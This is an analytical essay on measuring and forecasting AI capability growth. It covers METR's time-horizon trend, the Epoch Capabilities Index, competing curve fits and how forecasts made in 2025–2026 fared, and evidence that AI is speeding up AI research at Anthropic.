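For example, a model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a time horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. It has a 65% chance of completing a 64-minute task and a 35% chance of completing a 256-minute one. Its 80% time horizon, the length of tasks it completes four times out of five, is about 26 minutes.

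A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ from task to task. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

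In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table gives the figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, with the equivalent growth per year.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (3.6× a year) | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (4.6× a year) | 130.8 days (6.9× a year) |
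| Since 2024 | 108.9 days (10× a year) | 88.6 days (17× a year) |

Doubling times are shorter for more recent periods with either set of tasks, which suggests that growth sped up. But the change of tasks alone raised the estimated growth rate since 2023 by 26%. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

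A mistaken penalty in METR's fitting method also affected its early figures by making the curves too shallow. According to METR (2026), this tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which would make the trend look steeper. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, after publishing the figures in the table.

By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

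That is roughly 110 days, faster than the January figure for models since 2023 but slower than the one for models since 2024. Because the tasks changed again, neither comparison can show whether growth has sped up or slowed down. The new figure is at least consistent with individual models. Going from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to a 40-hour week in September 2026 takes about three and a half doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

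### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best models eventually score close to 100% on any one benchmark, after which it can no longer measure their progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

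Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the scores together. It can compare two models even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take.

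Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary scale that assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A growth rate of 15 points a year therefore means little by itself, but it can be compared with an earlier rate of 8.

Epoch AI found roughly that change. The best score had been rising about 8 points a year, and from around April 2024 it rose about 15, an acceleration of 90%. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI later found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6.

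When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, 6 points a year is a doubling every ten months, and 14 points a year is a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. The match is not independent confirmation, because the conversion came from comparing the two measures.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

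Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up by fitting eight curves to each of four measures and comparing how well they predicted later models' scores. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Progress it describes |
|---|---|
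| One straight line | Constant |
| Two straight lines | Separate starting level and speed for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant, with one possible change of speed |
| Log-augmented line | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Acceleration at a constant rate |
| Power law | Acceleration set by a fitted exponent |
| Exponential | Speed itself grows exponentially |
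| Hyperbolic | Progress becomes infinite at a finite date |

For METR's measure, one straight line already means exponential growth, because the test used the logarithm of the time horizon.

To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models and measured its errors on later ones. It then added one more observation to the early group and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, and checked whether removing individual observations would change which curve ranked first.

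Two straight lines gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves also predicted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four statistical models fit METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

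WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which would make a change in speed hard to detect.

A forecaster in September 2024 also could not have used the two-line model to predict how fast reasoning models would improve, because the first ones had only just appeared.

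### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

The ECI's acceleration began around April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. This may be because the best non-reasoning models also began improving faster around then. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5 almost a year later, but GPT-4.5 had reached 137.6 by February 2025. The average gain of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year in which they gained 11 points.

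Some of the speed-up in 2024 may have come from other models overtaking GPT-4, which was far ahead when it came out. The timing of the speed-up is also uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130. Epoch AI points out that developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning length and computation per answer over the same few months, so its division of models into two kinds is not exact.

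Comparing similar models gives better evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. V3, released in December 2024, scored 133.1, and R1, released less than four weeks later, scored 139.7. The 6.6-point gain is more than a year of progress at the average rate for non-reasoning models, and the two models' 90% intervals don't overlap.

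OpenAI relied on a very large pretraining run to improve GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, came out three days earlier and scored four points higher. I find comparisons like this more convincing than the fitted break dates, although they only show that reasoning models started at a higher level, not why they also improved faster afterwards.

The faster growth lasted well into 2026. The best ECI score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or 18 points a year. If the gains had come only from a one-time switch to reasoning, growth should have returned to its earlier rate by then.

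### Is every tenfold increase equally hard?

On METR's graph, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether those steps are equally hard for AI, using METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR had assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of that relationship from the data.

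Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Outside that range, METR's assumption worked fairly well. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. To check that they were not just fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their statistical models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy.

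This could have created a false acceleration, because leading models crossed that range during the supposed speed-up. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in February 2025. A small improvement in capability during those two years could have looked like a large increase in time horizon.

However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's original ones. METR's straight-line assumption had apparently smoothed over the flat range, so its graph tracked ability better than it tracked time. The finding therefore makes METR's figures in minutes less reliable as literal times for models in that range, but it does little to explain away the bend in the graph. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

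They warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than 30 hours, where their data end. METR's newest estimates depend on tasks that long.

### Does capability have a scale?

Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that nobody has a proper scale for AI capability. To say that progress is accelerating, one needs a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. A person who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. Similarly, AI benchmarks can usually rank models, but they can't show how large the gaps between them are.

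The sizes of the gaps between models' ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve in the index's formula, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Under this curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same improvement in capability as going from 50% to 73%. Other curves fit benchmark scores about as well. Lewis thinks this choice has little effect on the overall picture. He is more worried that the formula assumes the same basic shape for every benchmark, only shifted or stretched. Without this assumption, the scores would show only how the models rank.

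Benchmark designers also choose problems that distinguish between the best current models, so a change in the kind of benchmarks they build could look like a change in the models. Lewis argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may come from a shared measurement problem, in which case the two measures would not confirm each other.

He objects that the time horizon's minutes of human work are not units of capability. If they were, Claude Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 would be larger than all the progress AI had made before Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale removes that odd result, but the data don't prove that it is the right scale.

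Lewis is right that there is no single correct rate of progress in general capability. This objection matters less for a forecast about a specific metric. We can test whether a model finishes half of a defined set of week-long tasks, even if nobody knows how much more "capable" that makes it than a model that can finish day-long ones. The objection also doesn't affect the comparison between DeepSeek's two models, which mainly requires knowing which one is better. It undermines forecasts that extend a line on a graph of capability and assume that the models' usefulness will grow at the same rate.

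### Errors in the human times

METR's method treats the human time for each task as exact, but many of these times are rough. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample of people as small and biased, and the tasks as unrealistic.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times matter, allowing for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and times that METR had estimated. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but including failed attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons too long or too short by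 a factor of 2.3.

The trend is more reliable than the individual values because an error that multiplies every value by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. If all the human completion times are twice as long as they should be, the time horizons are too, but their doubling time doesn't change. The same reasoning applies to METR's testers, who, METR admits, know less about each task than someone who does it for work and therefore probably take longer.

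An error that depends on the length of the task doesn't cancel out. If METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, those tasks would appear too short, and growth in the time horizon would appear too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The small changes in doubling time also apply only to METR's chosen tasks, and the January update had already shown that different tasks can change the result by more than 10%.

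### Work without a checkable answer

The new driver works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and so do the benchmarks used to measure its effect. METR's earlier tasks had clear criteria for success that a program could score, which made them similar to the problems developers use for reinforcement learning. All three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study rely heavily on maths and programming. They may therefore show the new driver's effect where it is strongest, just as Nvidia's thousandfold gain was measured only on the kind of arithmetic its chips were designed for.

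METR's November update included work that requires more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

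Epoch AI got a similar result with tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest ECI scores.

Companies' internal data also suggest a gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used ECI scores to estimate the 80% time horizons of models at OpenAI and Google. These estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the time horizons the companies had measured on their own work. Some of the gap may come from converting ECI scores to time horizons. METR (2026) acknowledges that its 80% and 50% time horizons are not fully independent, since one simple curve determines both. But errors in the curve would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

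These results show that models are worse at judgment than at coding, but not that their judgment is improving more slowly. METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, though time horizons differ widely between them. To find out whether the 2024 speed-up extended to judgment, researchers would need to test models from before and after the change on the same judgment tasks. The closest test in Epoch AI's study, WeirdML, is about programming.

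Skills learned on checkable problems may also carry over to other work. A model that learns to notice mistakes in a proof might get better at noticing them in an argument. But some work gives very little feedback to train on. When a researcher chooses a new direction, it can take years to learn whether the choice was good, and nobody learns how the alternatives would have turned out. If the skills this work needs improve only through transfer from maths and coding, extending the time-horizon trend would overestimate progress on them.

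### AI research as a possible new driver

AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to the company's internal information. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

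The ECI scores of Anthropic's public models give some support to the faster rate. They rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But if the comparison ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out less than two weeks before Fable 5, the later rate is only 1.3 times the earlier one, so a single model can account for much of the apparent acceleration.

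The public scores also can't show what caused it. METR had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Programs can also check only part of AI research. They can measure whether a change makes training more efficient, but deciding what to measure takes judgment, which METR tested by asking models to design evaluations.

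## Forecasts made after the 2024 change, checked against 2026

Forecasters writing in 2025 and early 2026 knew that reasoning models had arrived and that AI capability seemed to be growing faster. They still had to decide how much of the older data to use and whether the faster growth would last. Several of their forecasts can now be checked against later measurements. Most of these forecasts were too low, including some that allowed for faster growth.

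### One starting point, four growth rates

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. The table extends this figure to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and to the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | September 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend since 2019 | 13 hours | 18 hours |
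| 4.3 months | METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2023 | 22 hours | 42 hours |
| 3.6 months | Figure reported in November 2026 | 30 hours | 63 hours |
| 2.9 months | METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2024 | 46 hours | 116 hours |

METR had published three of these rates by the end of January 2026, so a forecaster could have used its numbers to support anything from 18 to 116 hours. The forecasts differ only in how many older models they include, and therefore in how much weight they give to growth before reasoning models.

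Press reports in November put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours, closest to the forecast from the fastest rate in the table. The comparison is rough because Kinniment and colleagues had switched to a new set of tasks, and METR's January change of tasks had raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%.

The forecast also depends on which model it starts from. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 gives a time horizon of 54 hours at the end of 2026 instead of 42. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times are more reliable than the time horizons themselves, so a forecast of the growth rate is easier to check than a forecast in hours.

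Some expectations had been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that a huge increase in reinforcement learning would produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. He estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer term, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before.

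### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues drew a very different conclusion from METR's data. In their February 2026 paper, recent progress comes from two technologies, each with its own S-curve. One is the base model, which developers improved with more data and larger pretraining runs. The other is reasoning. Their equation multiplies the two:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

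Here *base* and *reasoning* are S-curves that depend on a model's release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. For a model that does not reason, the last term is zero. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because they assume that reasoning makes a good base model much better but cannot exist without one. They say this assumption needs much more testing.

They also prove a theorem about a simpler version, in which k S-curves of the same shape reach their turning points at equal intervals. The turning point of an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling, where it gains the most in absolute terms. A single S-curve grows at a rate proportional to the share of its ceiling that it has not yet reached. When several are multiplied together, their growth rates add up:

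growth rate of the product = (1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + … + (1 − f_k)

Here f₁ is the fraction of its ceiling that the first component has reached, and time is scaled so that each component initially grows at a rate of 1. With three components, the product at first grows at a rate of about 3. The rate falls to about 2 when the first component levels off, then to about 1, and finally to almost zero. By the last turning point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow at most fourfold after that.

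Growth slows each time a component levels off, and it stays steady only if a new component replaces it. This is a mathematical version of the argument about successive S-curves that Kurzweil and others made about computing.

The theorem doesn't account for the measured speed-up in AI progress in 2024, because in the simplified version the growth rate can only fall. The full equation can produce such a speed-up, because reasoning contributes nothing until developers add it. The theorem therefore describes what happens after the last breakthrough, but not how often breakthroughs come. Ge and colleagues say that forecasters can judge that only from knowledge of the field.

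### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single S-curve to the models' time horizons, with a turning point of 6 June 2025. Their two-part model had two turning points, 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

They then compared how closely different curves fit the time horizons. Their paper gives mean squared errors, which make sense only if the horizons are in minutes. The last column of the table shows the square root of each, which is a typical error.

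| Curve | What the fitting method tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Time horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | Success or failure on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of the time horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | Success or failure on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
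| Product of two exponentials | Success or failure on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve looks by far the best, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues chose by minimising the error in this table. The last row shows how much the choice of fitting method matters. A product of two exponentials can copy METR's exponential almost exactly if the contribution from reasoning is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its squared error is over eight times that of METR's exponential because it was fitted to match something else. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair.

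Measuring errors in minutes also gives the early models almost no effect on the fit. A curve that misses GPT-5's 137-minute time horizon by 20% is off by 27 minutes, while one that gives GPT-4 a tenth of its roughly 4-minute horizon is off by less than 4 minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts almost 60 times as much. The S-curve's shape therefore depends mostly on a handful of models from 2025.

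A logarithmic scale suits these data better because it treats equal percentage errors equally, and the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its size. For example, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An error of a few hours is small for that model but would be enormous for GPT-4.

METR says on its time-horizon page that it does not fit S-curves because it sees no sign that growth has slowed, and without one, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, two S-curves that start out the same but have ceilings of 20 and 200 hours are still within about 10% of each other at a time horizon of two hours. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to tell them apart.

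This argument applies especially to the reasoning component. Only seven of the 15 models could reason at length, and they were released over 14 months. The fitted turning point was more than six months after the last of those releases.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth in AI were fragile. They consider such growth plausible and did not claim to have shown that AI was levelling off. They were right that a very close fit, such as the R² of 0.98 that METR reported for its exponential, does not rule out other curves. Their own S-curve also fitted closely, but it failed almost immediately.

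### Checking the turning points

The single S-curve reached half its ceiling in June 2025, when it was still below GPT-5's 137 minutes, so the ceiling cannot be much above four and a half hours. METR had already published a higher figure, about five hours for Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. Opus 4.6 followed in February, and even the bottom of its interval was above the ceiling.

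Greenblatt's figures also show the doubling time getting shorter. On an S-curve it should get longer, reaching twice its initial length at the turning point, where the growth rate has fallen to half its initial value.

The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026, so results from AI models released before then could not show which forecast was better. Those results did suggest that both forecasts were too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives about four hours in February 2026, or six and a half after allowing for METR's change of tasks, but Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours.

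The two-part model predicts that growth will level off after July, when the exponential gives about seven hours. Both components would then be at least halfway to their ceilings, so together they could add at most a fourfold gain, to under 30 hours. The true limit should be much lower, since the base component would have passed its turning point 18 months earlier.

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours is above even the generous limit. Raising that limit by 55%, as for GPT-5, would put it at about 42 hours, so the new figure alone doesn't strictly rule out the forecasting model. But the reported doubling time of 3.6 months gives no sign that growth levelled off in the summer.

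Measurements on METR's older tasks could not have settled this, because they were unreliable above 16 hours. METR also skips some models. In mid-2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no published time horizon.

The November 2024 turning point for base models is the hardest to check, because developers now train almost all their best models to reason. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released three months after that date, was still a large improvement on earlier models that did not reason, but one model is not enough to tell whether growth later slowed.

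### A forecast of 24 hours

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reviews her 14 January forecast of the longest time horizon AI would reach on software tasks by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

She started from Opus 4.5's five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. Her median of 24 hours implies a doubling every 5.8 months. Reaching 40 hours would take a doubling every 4.4 months, slightly slower than the average since 2023 that METR published the same month. She therefore gave growth at the recent average only about a one-in-five chance.

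By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Given very precise instructions, AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

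Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. To get there from Opus 4.6, the time horizon would have to double about every three and a half months, almost exactly the rate reported in November. If Astra's 40 hours is right, AI had reached the top of her January range by September. Another four months of growth at the November rate would bring the time horizon to about 85 hours. The March guess may still prove slightly too high, but it was far closer than the January one.

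Cotra made her two forecasts seven weeks apart, using the same measure. In January she modestly adjusted a six-year average, most of which came from before reasoning models. In March she gave much more weight to the latest models. That would have been a mistake if Opus 4.6 had been unusually good and progress had then slowed. Nobody could rule that out at the time, because the interval for the model's measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

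She also doubts that very long time horizons mean the same thing as short ones. Several people cannot easily share an hour of debugging, because the programmer has to keep the whole problem in mind, but they can usually divide a project that would take one person a month. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on a project of any size, with some AI agents managing others.

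In that case, the step from 100 hours to 1,000 could be much easier than the step from one hour to ten. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar unevenness among short tasks. But Cotra thinks dividing up long projects probably won't work completely, because people working on them benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take.

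### Two predictions of a slowdown

Other forecasters looked at what was driving the growth and expected it to slow. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid gains from reasoning to converge with the overall trend by 2026, because the compute for reinforcement learning could not keep growing so much faster than developers' total budgets.

Another forecast, made just after METR's January 2026 update, used similar reasoning. It estimated recent growth in the time horizon at about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024, and predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

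Capability growth has not slowed so far. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's later study sped up, and the best score on its capabilities index rose even faster between October 2025 and June 2026. The growth rate reported in November 2026 was 10× a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's expectation about capability was therefore wrong. The second forecast has a year left.

The reasoning about compute may still have been right. Developers do not publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot check whether growth in that compute slowed. If it did, something else must have kept capability growing.

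### Can AI choose good experiments?

One possible new driver is AI research done by AI. Unlike earlier drivers, it grows with the trend it drives. A better model can immediately help build the next one, but it does not automatically lead to more spending on chips.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models decide which experiments are worth doing, separately from how well they carry them out. They gave models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data for pretraining or making a model resistant to adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results but never wrote the code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments.

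Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and last up to 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. They had the same coding model and limits but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard for comparison.

The main measure is a compute multiplier:

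compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

Both times are for reaching the same score, the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

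These results are compatible. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the computing time doubles, and reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 in 20 hours and 1.1 after 40, so its multiplier is 2. A model that is always 0.2 ahead has a multiplier of 4 and reaches 1.2 after 40 hours. Doubling the multiplier therefore raises the final score by only 9%.

If scores also rise more slowly near the expert's level than far below it, steady improvement in the models alone could make the multiplier accelerate. The change in December 2025 might then reflect how scores rise on these problems rather than a new source of progress. Models could equally have suddenly become better at choosing useful experiments early. TasteVal's headline results do not show which explanation is right.

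Forecasts depend heavily on which of the two measures is used. Extending the recent trend for a year gives another 16-fold gain in compute efficiency, while extending the trend in final scores gives less than a twofold gain. The faster trend is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for its doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which implies a gain of between fivefold and 130-fold over a year.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the automation of AI research. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The estimated probability that improving research judgment would be enough to sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that success on TasteVal's eight problems, which have quick, easily checked results, carries over to research at leading companies. TasteVal also does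 not test the choice of which problems to work on.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. The pilot used a single task whose result was easy to measure, and it did not test how much either model helps compared with no AI.

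### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI speeding up its own development comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for over eleven weeks, until late October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

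METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged growth rate. He argues that the scores of internal models rule out that interpretation. Outsiders who extrapolate from public releases therefore have less information about recent growth than the companies do.

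Including other developers' models lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. If its earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration would come from an error in the starting point.

The combined growth of several companies can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this for revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic about 10× a year, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Extrapolating the acceleration would put combined growth above 10× a year, while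 the separate trends imply that it will approach 10× and stay there.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Taken literally, that figure means progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although it thinks other factors influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. It found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

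Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking the most important steps in this argument. The company removed estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, according to METR to avoid helping other AI developers. METR saw the redacted material and still reached its conclusions with "significant uncertainty". Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

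*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the redacted public version of a report that Anthropic wrote in August with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97.

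That small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

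AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion covers only benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely those scores track real-world ability.

### Will the acceleration build on itself?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must be working much more than twice as fast if overall progress has doubled. She did not see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from training compute, which has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving by more than twice the old rate. If a fraction s of the old growth came from compute, then:

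speed-up of algorithms = (2 − s) / (1 − s)

This gives 2.5 if s is one third and 3 if it is one half, the range Cotra considers reasonable. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, she uses 2 to 3.

Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In the simple model she uses, progress depends on the square root of each. If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, a 2–3× speed-up in algorithms requires a 4–9× speed-up in researchers' work. She raises this to about 10× because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about 12×, though people can easily misjudge how much AI helps them.

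The forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed that AI could not speed up its own research without more compute. Cotra's calculation conflicts with that assumption, which has already failed if METR is right about Anthropic. Compute still limits progress in Cotra's model, but less strongly, because extra research work can partly make up for a shortage.

The future pace of progress depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI must contribute more each year just to keep progress at twice the old rate. Progress would gradually slow again if AI's contribution stopped growing, but the acceleration would build on itself if that contribution grew quickly enough.

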